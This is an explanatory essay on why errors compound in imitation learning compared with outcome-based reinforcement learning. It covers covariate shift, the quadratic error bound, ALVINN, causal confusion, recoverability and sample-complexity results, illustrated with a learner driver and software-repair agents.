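# Compounding errors in imitation learning and recovery learned from outcomes

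## Learning from demonstrations and learning from outcomes

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task by copying an expert's recorded behavior. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, list self-driving cars, helicopter flight and text generation among its uses. The best-known weakness of imitation learning is compounding error. Even a system that copies well can make a small mistake that puts it in a situation the recordings do not cover, where it is likely to make a larger one. In reinforcement learning, the system instead makes its own attempts at the task, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. Its attempts include mistakes, so it has a chance to learn how to get back on course after one, which researchers call *recovery*.

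### The vocabulary, with a learner driver

A learner driver has watched a skilled driver complete many perfect laps of a circuit but has never touched a steering wheel. At each moment, the car's *state* consists of its position on the track, its speed and the direction it points. The driver responds with an *action*, such as turning the wheel two degrees to the left. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical parameters, written θ.

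A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in that sequence. If a driver adjusts the wheel ten times a second over a two-minute lap, the horizon is 1,200. The skilled driver is called the *expert*, but Foster and colleagues allow the expert to be any policy, not necessarily the best one.

The environment produces each new state from the current state and the action, so the learner driver's errors affect which states come next, whereas a wrong label in a task such as labeling photographs doesn't affect which photograph comes next. The driver's errors also lead to unfamiliar states, because every state in the perfect laps lies close to the ideal line. The learner has seen hundreds of examples of how to take a bend from the right position, but none of what to do with two wheels on the grass.

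### Two training objectives

*Behavior cloning* is the simplest form of imitation learning. It turns the recordings into pairs, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the label, and fits the policy to them by supervised learning. Training looks for the parameters that give the highest probability to the expert's actions in the states the expert visited.

$$\max_{\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi_\theta\big(a^{E}_{i,h} \mid s^{E}_{i,h}\big)$$

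Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, i indexes the n recorded trajectories, h indexes the steps, and E marks the expert. The logarithm turns a long product of probabilities into a sum. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains that the sum is easier and more stable to compute, and that the same θ maximizes both. If the expert steered left and the policy gave that action a probability of 0.9, the step adds −0.11 to the sum; at a probability of 0.01, it adds −4.61. The formula does not measure what happens when the learner drives.

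*Outcome reinforcement learning*, or outcome RL, drops the recordings. Let τ be a trajectory that the policy itself produces, and R(τ) the score of its result, for instance 1 if the car completes the lap and 0 if it leaves the track. The objective is the expected score of the policy's own attempts:

$$\max_{\theta}\; J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

No formula tells the learner how the score would change with θ, so it has to estimate the change from samples. The basic method, an algorithm named REINFORCE, runs an attempt to its end and then makes this update:

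$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(R(\tau)-b\big)\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction to move the parameters to make action a_h more probable in state s_h, and α sets the step size. The baseline b is a reference score, such as the average score of earlier attempts. Santana shows that subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged and can make learning much less noisy.

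Suppose earlier attempts succeeded four times in ten, so b is 0.4. If the learner now completes a lap, every action in that lap gets a weight of +0.6 and becomes more likely. If it crashes, every action gets a weight of −0.4 and becomes less likely. This method is crude because a clumsy swerve in a completed lap also becomes more likely, and a well-taken bend before a crash becomes less likely. Useful learning takes many attempts, and it happens because clumsy swerves are more common in laps that fail.

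Gradient ascent on the behavior-cloning objective uses the same sum of gradients, but it weights every step by 1 and uses the expert's states and actions instead of the learner's. The two methods therefore differ in where the states come from and in what the training signal contains.

A behavior-cloning dataset contains the states the expert visited. Outcome RL trains on the states the current policy reaches, which researchers call *on-policy* data. If the learner keeps drifting wide at the third bend, the next batch of training data will contain many wide exits from that bend.

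A demonstration supplies an answer at every step, or 1,200 answers in the example lap. An outcome supplies one number for the whole lap, and a pass-or-fail outcome carries at most one bit of information. *On-Policy Distillation*, from Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of a model that answers "21" to a mathematics question. Outcome feedback marks 21 as wrong but doesn't identify whether the model confused the order of operations or made an arithmetic mistake. The same article compares outcome RL to learning chess by playing without a coach, and imitation to watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice will rarely reach.

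Some methods combine the learner's own states with a signal at every step. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an expert labels the states that the learner reached. In *on-policy distillation*, a stronger "teacher" model grades each piece of a weaker model's attempt. Both require an expert that is available during training and can provide the right action in the unusual states the learner reaches.

Outcome RL needs no such expert, but someone must be able to score the result, and the learner must sometimes succeed. If every attempt scores 0, the baseline soon settles at 0 too, and the policy stops changing. Whether demonstrations or rewards are easier to provide depends on the task. Foster and colleagues observe that in many domains, such as robotic grasping, it is simple to demonstrate the behavior but hard to write a reward that would produce it. In software repair, the reward tends to be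 easier to provide. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI models for programming, argues that reinforcement learning suits the field because the correctness of a whole trajectory is ill-defined, while anyone can check whether a test suite passes.

### The same objectives for a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop: it writes a command, reads the result and writes the next command. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail how the terms "state" and "action" apply to such an agent. An agent fixing a bug in a code repository cannot see the full condition of the repository and its running processes, only the text that its commands print. It therefore acts on the history of the bug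 report and every action and output so far, and this history serves as the state.

An action is one turn, in which the agent reasons and then calls a tool, for example to open a file, edit some lines or run the tests. The loop ends when the agent submits its repair or reaches a limit. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) set that limit during reinforcement learning at 150 turns and 108,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The horizon of the same task is therefore a hundred or so steps if each turn counts as a step, or many thousands if each token does.

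The outcome is whether the tests pass. Song and colleagues use two groups of tests: those that failed before the repair because of the bug and must now pass, and those that passed before and must still pass. The basic score is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

Both objectives carry over with little change. A turn is a string of tokens, and its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of those tokens, each given the history and the tokens before it. Behavior cloning becomes next-token training on an expert's transcripts, which language-model developers call *supervised fine-tuning*. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) treats each turn of a transcript as one training pair, with the history as input and the turn as the answer. It leaves the environment's text out of the objective because the agent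 doesn't need to learn to predict what the tests will print. For outcome RL, Golubev and colleagues have the model attempt each problem ten times, subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score, and apply the result to every token of that attempt. This is the calculation that gave the learner driver +0.6 or −0.4, except that they also rescale the result and penalize attempts that run long.

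The agent's own words are part of its state, which has no close counterpart on the race track. Lauffer and colleagues point out that an agent can drift away from its training data through its own reasoning and commands as well as through changes to the code. If it wrongly writes at turn 5 that the fault is in the date parser, that sentence is normally still in its input at turn 50.

### Where present agents stand

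Current agents usually go through several kinds of training. The first is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token of mostly human text. *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (Understanding AI, 2025) reports that machine-learning researchers count this as imitation too, with human authors as the experts. Fine-tuning on demonstrations usually follows, and then often outcome RL. Song and colleagues describe these last two stages as the typical sequence for software agents. Some developers add other stages. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all went through on-policy distillation after pretraining.

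The share of improvement that comes from each stage varies widely between projects. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Song and colleagues started with a 32-billion-parameter model that solved fewer than 10 percent of them. It solved 57.8 percent after fine-tuning on transcripts from stronger models, and 61.4 percent after outcome RL. Golubev and colleagues raised a 72-billion-parameter model from 11 percent to 20 percent by fine-tuning, and then to 39 percent by outcome RL. Demonstrations produced most of the improvement in the first project, and outcome RL produced most of it in the second. The projects used different models and data, so the figures don't establish which method is better.

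The stages also overlap. Golubev and colleagues fine-tuned their model without a stronger teacher. They ran it on its training problems, kept the 6,548 attempts whose repairs passed the tests, and trained it to copy those. Song and colleagues did use teachers, but discarded every teacher transcript that ended in failure. In both cases the model learned by copying only attempts that had passed a test suite. A "pure imitator", which has learned only from demonstrations, is therefore one end of a range, and even an agent trained without reinforcement learning may have learned partly from outcomes. It is harder to tell where the most capable commercial systems fall on this range because, as Song and colleagues complain, their developers disclose little about training.

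### ALVINN

Engineers had trouble with demonstrations that lacked examples of recovery long before language models existed. In 1988, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University presented a neural network for following roads, which he described in a technical report, *ALVINN* (1989), short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. The network steered the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van. Its inputs were a 30 by 32 video image, an 8 by 32 laser range image, and one unit that registered whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings. A layer of 29 hidden units connected these inputs to 45 steering directions, from sharp left to sharp right.

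The University of Washington course slides *Imitation Learning* call ALVINN the original deep imitation learning system. However, Pomerleau trained its first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than on a human's driving. Each image was paired with the steering direction that would bring a van to the center of the road seven meters ahead. The images showed the road at many positions and angles, so the training data already included many off-center views. The network then drove the van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus.

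Pomerleau next planned to train the network on real images while a person drove, but he foresaw a problem. He wrote that the network must "not solely be shown examples of accurate driving ..." after a mistake, but a competent driver demonstrates only accurate driving.

Pomerleau carried out the plan in a 1991 follow-up, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. A person drove the Navlab for about five minutes at roughly four miles per hour while the network learned to match the steering to the camera image. To supply the missing states, software shifted each image left and right in steps of 0.25 meters, up to 1.75 meters each way, which produced 14 extra views. Pomerleau then adjusted the driver's steering direction to suit each view. He also kept a changing store of 200 varied scenes so that training on a long straight stretch would not erase what the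 network had learned about bends. The trained network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, and handled parts of the road that were not in its training data. Pomerleau argued that the shifted images were necessary, but he reported no run without them to measure the difference.

The remedy also depended on the fairly simple geometry of road-following. One camera image was enough to compute both the view from half a meter to the left and the steering that leads back to the center. No similar calculation is available for a software agent that has misread a bug. Its training data will include that situation only if someone writes it in or the agent reaches it on its own, and then either an expert has to supply the right next step or the agent has to find it by trying things until the tests pass.

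## Covariate shift and the quadratic growth of error

An imitation learner's actions affect its later inputs, so those inputs can differ from its training data. Researchers call this mismatch *covariate shift*. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that it leads to compounding errors and derived a bound on the learner's extra cost that grows with the square of the horizon.

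### Two distributions of states

"Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input. Under covariate shift, the right answer for each input is the same in training and in use, but the inputs occur with different frequencies. A policy's inputs are states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider the distribution of states at step h when a policy π has chosen every earlier action. With that distribution written as d_π^h, the average over the whole task is:

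$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} d_\pi^{h}$$

Behavior cloning trains the policy on states drawn from the expert's distribution, d_{π^E}. Once the policy acts on its own, its states come from d_π. Covariate shift is the difference between these two distributions. In the extreme case, the policy reaches states the expert never visits. *Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026) describes this as small errors taking an agent out of the "support" of its dataset, meaning the states for which it has examples.

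We can quantify this with a simplified version of the learner driver's circuit. The car is either on the track or off it, and the expert is always on it. At each step on the track, the learner has probability ε of making a steering error that takes the car off the track. No demonstration shows how to get back, so the car stays off until the attempt ends. The loss is 1 for each step off the track, starting with the step of the error, and 0 for each step on it.

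The car is still on the track after h steps with probability (1 − ε)^h. The expected cost of an attempt is the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the car is off the track:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^h\big) \;=\; H-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\big)}{\varepsilon}$$

For ε = 0.01 and H = 100, this comes to about 37. If a marshal put the car back on the track immediately after every slip, the learner would slip once per attempt on average, and the expected cost would be 1.

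The same policy chooses the wrong action 1 percent of the time on the expert's laps, but is in the wrong place 37 percent of the time on laps it drives without a marshal. A test on held-out demonstrations would show only the 1 percent error rate.

We can measure the covariate shift with the total variation distance, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The expert spends no time off the track and the learner spends 37 percent of its time there, so the distance is 0.37.

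Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, prove a general upper bound on this distance. Their tasks have no fixed end, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, so 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon. The distance between the two state distributions is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average disagreement between learner and expert on the expert's states. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 99, so a disagreement of 1 percent could produce a distance of up to 0.99, at which the learner and the expert share almost no states.

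### Deriving the bound

In the general argument, the only assumptions about the task are that it lasts H steps and that each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε_h be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's at step h, in states from the expert's own driving. Let ε be the average of ε_h over all steps, which is the error rate estimated by testing on held-out demonstrations. For simplicity, suppose that the expert always takes the same action in a given state.

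Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, it does exactly what the expert would have done, so it only reaches states that the expert could also have reached. The error rate on the expert's states therefore still applies, and the first disagreement happens at step h with probability at most ε_h.

After that disagreement the learner may be anywhere, and ε no longer gives any information about how it will behave. The argument assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at step h and at each of the H − h steps that remain. The expert's costs over the same steps are at least 0, so the learner's extra cost is at most H − h + 1. Multiplying each probability by its cost and adding over all steps gives:

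$$J_{\text{cost}}(\pi)-J_{\text{cost}}(\pi^E)\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon_h\,(H-h+1)$$

Here J_cost is the expected total cost of a policy, so lower is better. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum equals εH(H + 1)/2, or 50.5 for the example. In the lecture notes *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues (2025) count only the steps after the mistake and get εH(H − 1)/2, or 49.5. Both are about half of εH². The true cost in the example is lower, at 37, because the sum includes the cost of a possible slip at step 80 even in attempts where the car had already left the track at step 20.

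The theorem itself has no factor of one half. In the form that Ross and colleagues give it, it reads:

$$J_{\text{cost}}(\pi)\;\le\;J_{\text{cost}}(\pi^E)+H^2\varepsilon$$

The factor of one half disappears because ε is only an average over the steps, and the errors may all fall on the first step, which is the worst time for them. The expected number of errors on an expert's lap is Hε. If they all fall on the first step, each one spoils all H steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is H²ε.

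Foster and colleagues note that Ross and Bagnell needed only three states to show that this bound can't be improved in general. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) gives a similar problem for tasks with no fixed end, with a start state and two others that the system never leaves once it enters them. The same layout works with a fixed horizon. Suppose one of the two final states has a cost of 0 per step and the other has a cost of 1, and the expert always picks the first. A learner with an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could make all its errors at the start, picking the wrong state in one attempt out of ten and incurring a cost of 100 each time. Its expected cost is 10, which is exactly H²ε.

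The table compares these quantities for the track.

| Error rate ε | Horizon H | Cost if every slip is undone at once, εH | Cost if the car never returns | Sum with equal error rates, εH(H + 1)/2 | Theorem, εH² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 5.05 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 20.1 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 50.5 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 5,005 | 10,000 |

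At an error rate of 0.001, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps raises the expected number of steps off course from 4.9 to 18.8, nearly fourfold, if the car never returns after a slip. A longer attempt gives the car more chances to slip and leaves more steps remaining when it does. If a marshal returns the car after each slip, only the number of slips grows, so the expected number of steps off course doubles.

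### How to read the bound

The bound is an upper limit on error for the worst task that fits the assumptions. The University of Washington slides summarize it as "Error increases quadratically with time", which is true of the worst case but not necessarily of other tasks.

Even on the track, the growth is quadratic only while a slip remains unlikely over the whole attempt. An attempt of H steps can't cost more than H. At an error rate of 0.01 and a horizon of 1,000, the car almost always leaves the track early and the cost is 901. Doubling the horizon again would bring it to about 1,901, little more than twice as much. The theorem's limit of 10,000 for the 1,000-step horizon is correct but useless, since the cost can't exceed 1,000 anyway.

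Errors can compound even when the damage isn't permanent. Ross and colleagues cite an example that Kääriäinen published in 2006, in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. It is trained with the correct previous item as input, but in use it sees its own previous prediction instead. The formula for the expected number of mistakes assumes that each error flips the program from right to wrong or from wrong back to right, like a car that can return to the track only by making a second steering error. With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the formula gives about 29 mistakes. When the error rate is small, the number of mistakes still grows almost quadratically with the number of steps.

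*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) suggests reading the horizon in the bound as an *effective* horizon, the length of time over which one mistake can do damage, instead of the number of decisions in the task. If the marshal needs ten steps to bring the car back, each slip adds at most 10 to the total cost. At an error rate of 0.01, the expected cost is at most 10 over 100 steps and at most 20 over 200. This limit now grows in proportion to the length of the task. A related property, *recoverability*, is how little one wrong action adds to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

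Foster and colleagues point out that this worst-case result applies to the standard form of behavior cloning and doesn't rule out a better method that uses the same recordings.

### Failures that look like compounding

A copied policy can fail on a long task without any covariate shift, most simply because independent errors add up. Suppose the marshal is on duty, so that no slip affects the next step, but the race officials accept only laps without a slip. With an error rate of 0.01 per step, the chance of an acceptable lap is 13 percent at 200 steps and under 2 percent at 400. The chance of success falls exponentially with length, although the learner is as reliable at the last step as at the first. A low success rate on long tasks is therefore weak evidence of compounding, and an error rate that rises after a first mistake is better evidence.

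A policy may also generalize badly *within* the expert's states. If it has memorized its training laps, it will make mistakes on a new expert lap over the same circuit. This shows up directly as a much higher error rate on held-out demonstrations than on the training data. More demonstrations of the same kind should help.

The policy may instead be too simple to represent what the expert does, in which case the error is already high on the training data. The opposite condition, in which some setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the expert exactly, is called *realizability*. Even a large network can fall short of it. The University of Washington slides give the example of a multimodal expert, which has several distinct good options. If the expert passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, a policy that can output only one average direction will steer into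 the obstacle. The slides attribute this to the kind of probability distribution the policy can express, and recommend more expressive ones, such as a mixture of several bell curves.

Bagnell considers these explanations for the failures of a policy that learned to steer a car in a video game. The policy was a linear function of the screen image, and it soon drove off the road. Its errors on held-out data were close to its errors on the training data, so it hadn't memorized the examples. Even with a very large training set, it kept failing about three or four times per lap. The same kind of policy reached almost zero failures with the same number of expert labels when trained with DAgger, which uses the learner's own states, so the linear form wasn't the cause. This comparison is the strongest evidence for covariate shift because it changes little besides the source of the training states,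 though it covers only one game and one simple kind of policy.

### Causal confusion

A policy can also handle important states badly even when the demonstrations include them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imagined driving networks of the same design. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well on the recordings, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the lamp is on, even though braking is what turns the lamp on.

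Suppose, for illustration, that a recorded drive has 1,200 steps and four stops, and the driver brakes for 50 steps at each stop. The rule "brake if the lamp is on" is wrong twice per stop, at the first step of braking, when the lamp is still dark, and at the first step after braking ends, when the lamp is still lit. That makes eight errors in 1,200 steps, an error rate below 1 percent. But when the network drives, the lamp starts dark, so the car never brakes. The recording includes the decisive situation, an obstacle ahead and a dark lamp, but in only four steps.

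De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on simple control tasks and Atari games. They gave one policy the normal input and another the same input plus the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both policies had the same architecture, learned from the same demonstrations, and reached almost zero error on held-out data. With more demonstrations, the policy with the normal input approached the expert's score. The policy with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to match it, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the extra information predicted the held-out actions better than the other policy but played worse.

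They found the same pattern in driving results that Wang and colleagues had obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received the car's recent path as part of its input and the other did not. The policy with the history had lower prediction error on held-out data (0.83 versus 0.99), but it drove a shorter distance (145 units versus 269) and had more collisions (6.5 versus 3.4). It also needed more human interventions. The size of the effect is uncertain because the reported spread around the collision figures is almost as large as the figures themselves.

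As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose finding out which inputs cause the expert's actions. They train a single network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then search for the right subset. This search requires more than recordings of the expert. They either ask the expert what to do in states where the subsets lead to different actions, or run the policies and compare their scores.

Later researchers have looked for less demanding solutions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) covers only the case where the misleading cue is the previous action, which it calls the copycat problem, and its method learns from recordings alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the system's starting state and use the results to decide which inputs to hide from the policy, a method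 they tested on two small control problems. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze during training to keep the policy from relying on irrelevant parts of the image. None of these methods works by adding demonstrations of recovery.

### Is it a causal problem?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that these failures happen but reject the causal explanation. They argue that the policy in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could see every variable that mattered. With unlimited data covering every situation, ordinary behavior cloning would learn the right rule, because the recordings would contain enough moments when the lamp is on without an obstacle or off with one. They attribute the failure to too little data or too limited a policy. In either case, relying on a strongly predictive cue such as the previous action gives a low average error, and the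 remaining errors are concentrated in the few states where the cue is misleading.

Feedback can then sustain a mistake. In their example, a self-driving car learns that the previous action almost always predicts the current one. If it brakes once by mistake, its next input includes "previous action: brake", so it brakes again. They report that cars in several self-driving projects similarly kept braking once they had started. They consider this a particularly visible form of covariate shift.

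They also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported weak results from behavior cloning. Cloning gave reasonable results with better optimization and different kinds of policy, which supports their view that the original failures were partly due to how the policies were trained. They concede that the causal account would be right if the expert had relied on something the policy couldn't see, because no amount of data would then fix the policy.

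The two groups disagree mainly about how to fix the problem. If the policy has picked the wrong cause, someone should find out which inputs the expert uses. If it has too little data or too limited a form, more data or a richer policy may be enough. On either account, a low error rate on held-out demonstrations does not guarantee good driving. In the brake-lamp case, the expert did face an obstacle with a dark lamp, so the failure cannot be explained by that state being missing from the recordings. However, a car that fails to brake may spend up to 50 times as many steps in that state as the expert did.

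### Easy, hard and in between

Spencer and colleagues base their classification on how often the learner visits each state relative to the expert. They divide the learner's frequency by the expert's for each state and call the largest ratio C. If the learner spends 37 percent of its time off the track and the expert spent 1 percent there, the ratio is 37. If the expert never left the track, the ratio is infinite.

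In the regime they call *easy*, the policy can represent the expert exactly. Enough data then drives the error rate ε to zero, and H²ε with it, even when mistakes are hard to recover from. They advise collecting as much data as possible and using a flexible policy.

In the *hard* regime, the learner's policy can't match the expert exactly, and its errors can take it to states that the expert never visits and the recordings therefore don't cover. Quadratic growth is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the learner can consult the expert again. The track example behaves this way as long as the learner's error rate stays above zero.

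Between them lies what Spencer and colleagues call the *Goldilocks* regime. The policy still can't match the expert exactly, but the expert has visited every state at least occasionally, so C is finite. The extra cost of behavior cloning is then at most:

$$\min\big(H\,C\,u\,\varepsilon,\;\; H^2\varepsilon\big)$$

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. With an error rate of 0.001, a horizon of 200, C = 10 and u = 1, the first term is 2 and the second is 40, so a few recordings of recovery have lowered the limit by a factor of twenty. If C and u don't grow with the horizon, the first term grows only linearly with the horizon. But cloning can still be C times worse than it needs to be, because it weights the rare recovery states only by their share of the recordings.

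The same researchers propose a family of methods called ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) to remove that factor. In its simplest form, the current policy drives in a simulator to show which states it tends to reach. Training then multiplies the weight of each recorded state by the estimated ratio of how often the learner visits it to how often the expert did. If the learner is off the track 37 times as often as the expert was, each recorded return to the track counts 37 times. The new policy reaches different states, so the procedure repeats until the policy and the weights settle. The method needs a good simulator but no further help from the expert. Reweighting cannot make up for states that are missing from the recordings.

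Spencer and colleagues speculate that the middle regime is common in real applications, but they had trouble finding a standard benchmark that showed their method's advantage. With 25 recorded attempts per task, plain behavior cloning came close to the expert on nearly all of seven common control benchmarks. It scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496 on a simulated two-legged walker, and matched the expert's perfect 500 on balancing a pole. They conclude that such benchmarks belong to the easy regime and don't reproduce the compounding errors that engineers see in real robots.

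## When errors grow faster, more slowly or not at all

The performance gap between an imitator and the expert it copies can grow quadratically with the horizon, but in many tasks it grows only linearly, and in some it doesn't grow at all. In certain robot-control problems it can grow exponentially. The rate depends on how much damage one mistake does, whether the policy picks from a fixed list of actions or a continuous range, and what the demonstrations contain.

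### Recoverability

Foster and colleagues measure the damage from one mistake with a parameter μ:

$$\mu=\max_{s,\,a,\,h}\Big[\,Q^{E}_h\big(s,\pi^E(s)\big)-Q^{E}_h(s,a)\Big]_+$$

Here Q^E_h(s, a) is the expected reward from step h to the end if the policy takes action a in state s and the expert chooses every later action. The plus sign sets negative differences to zero. So μ is the largest loss in expected reward that one wrong action can cause if the expert acts afterwards. Spencer and colleagues write this quantity as u.

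On a wide, flat road, a car that drifts out of its lane can return. If the expert needs ten steps to steer back and each adds 1 to the loss, then μ is 10, however long the road is. On a road along a cliff edge, a wrong turn at the start adds 1 for every remaining step, so μ is about as large as H. Similarly, if a software agent deletes the only copy of a file it needs, no later command can complete the task. If a backup exists, the agent can restore the file in a turn or two and still pass the tests.

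The backup lowers μ without changing the policy, so developers can sometimes make errors easier to recover from instead of making the agent more accurate. But μ is a maximum over all states, so a single state where an error can't be recovered from is enough to raise it to H, even if errors are easy to correct everywhere else.

A small μ means that the expert could recover, which doesn't help a learner that has never seen how. The track example shows what changes when the learner can do it too. Suppose that a car off the track now has a probability r of returning at each step. Over a long attempt, the share of time it spends off the track settles at:

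$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+r}$$

With an error rate ε of 0.01 and a recovery probability r of 0.5 per step, the learner spends about 2 percent of its steps off course in the long run. Recovery reduces the expected cost over 100 steps from 37 to about 2, and over 200 steps from 114 to about 4. Each slip lasts two steps on average, and the cost grows linearly.

Even a much weaker ability to recover makes a large difference. With r = 0.05, the car takes 20 steps on average to return, and the expected cost is 14 over 100 steps and 31 over 200. The cost grows almost linearly once the attempt is much longer than the typical recovery. In a ten-step attempt, the car would rarely return in time, so its cost would grow almost as if it never returned.

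### How many demonstrations a longer task needs

These calculations take the error rate as given, but the error rate results from training. A developer also needs to know how many more demonstrations a longer task requires.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, answered this for tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, in which the right action may differ from one step to the next. After N demonstrations, a learner that copies the expert wherever it can has an extra cost of at most about:

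$$\frac{|S|\,H^2}{N}$$

The fraction |S|/N, which serves as the error rate ε, is roughly the chance that the learner meets a state at a given step that no demonstration reached at that step. With 20 states and 2,000 demonstrations, it is 0.01. If the horizon doubles, the learner needs four times as many demonstrations to keep its total extra cost the same.

They also proved that no method can do better in the worst case, even one that lets the learner act and receive the expert's action in each state it reaches. In N attempts the learner still misses some states. If it reaches one of them later, it has no data on what the expert would do there or where each action leads. In the tasks built for the proof, a wrong action in such a state lowers the learner's performance for the rest of the attempt.

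This result is stronger than the one by Ross and Bagnell, whose three-state example assumes the learner keeps making errors at a certain rate. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning would solve that example perfectly after a single demonstration.

An exact model of how actions change the state, such as a perfect simulator, can slow the growth of errors. If the learner has such a model and the expert is deterministic, the MIMIC-MD method reduces the growth from H² to at most H^{3/2} for a given number of demonstrations. It copies the expert in states that the demonstrations cover and uses the model to work out a policy for the others. Even with an exact model, no method can bring the growth below H in the worst case.

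### Why cloning can avoid the extra factor

Foster and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about ordinary behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, the objective that language-model developers use. Let R be the largest total reward in one attempt, n the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of candidate policies that training can choose from. If the expert is deterministic and is itself one of the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

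$$J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon does not appear on the right-hand side. Suppose there are a million candidates, the score is pass or fail (so R = 1), and δ is 0.05. Then about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a success rate within 10 percentage points of the expert's, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, so a measure of its complexity replaces the number of candidates.

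The proof compares the learner and the expert over whole attempts instead of single steps. Suppose the expert drives and the learner states at every step what it would have done. Let p be the probability that they disagree at least once. If they swap roles, this probability is still p, because the two attempts are identical until the first disagreement. An attempt without a disagreement earns what the expert would have earned, so the learner loses at most R times p.

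Each demonstration, whatever its length, therefore counts as one test of a candidate policy. A candidate that would go wrong somewhere in 1 percent of attempts will contradict about 1 percent of the demonstrations. After 500 demonstrations, the chance that it has matched them all is below 1 percent. The logarithm of |Π| appears because, with more candidates, it is more likely that at least one fits by luck.

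The older argument bounded the chance of a mistake anywhere in the attempt by multiplying the estimated error rate per step by H. That multiplication is unnecessary when the demonstrations already limit that chance.

If the learner can lose up to 1 at every step, R equals H and the bound grows linearly, because more can be lost over a longer attempt. Foster and colleagues prove that this linear growth is unavoidable in general, using an example with two states, two actions and a μ of 1. The result holds even for a learner that can consult the expert.

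### One rule or a separate rule for every step

Quadratic growth is unavoidable in one set of results and disappears in the other. The difference is whether the policy uses the same parameters at every step (*parameter sharing*).

The learner driver could learn one rule for the whole lap or a separate rule for each of its 1,200 steps. Each demonstration supplies 1,200 examples of a single rule, but only one example of each separate rule. Using separate rules also makes log |Π| about H times as large. This restores the missing factor of H in the bound of Foster and colleagues, so the extra cost grows as H for a pass-or-fail score and as H² for a cost at every step. The H² rate matches the result of Rajaraman and colleagues, whose setting permits separate rules.

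Expert queries are more valuable when the learner uses a separate rule for each step. Foster and colleagues show that, in this case, a version of DAgger replaces R in the bound with μ. If μ stays fixed as the task gets longer, the bound grows linearly instead of quadratically. Most practical systems don't need this improvement, because a neural network normally applies the same parameters at every step, as the transformers behind current language models do for every token.

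Realizability, the assumption that the expert is among the candidate policies, is harder to satisfy. If the best candidate still has some per-step error, the ordinary analysis multiplies that error by both R and the horizon H. Foster and colleagues avoid the dependence on H only by requiring the best candidate to match the expert closely over entire trajectories. For a long task, this is a much stronger requirement than matching the expert closely at each step.

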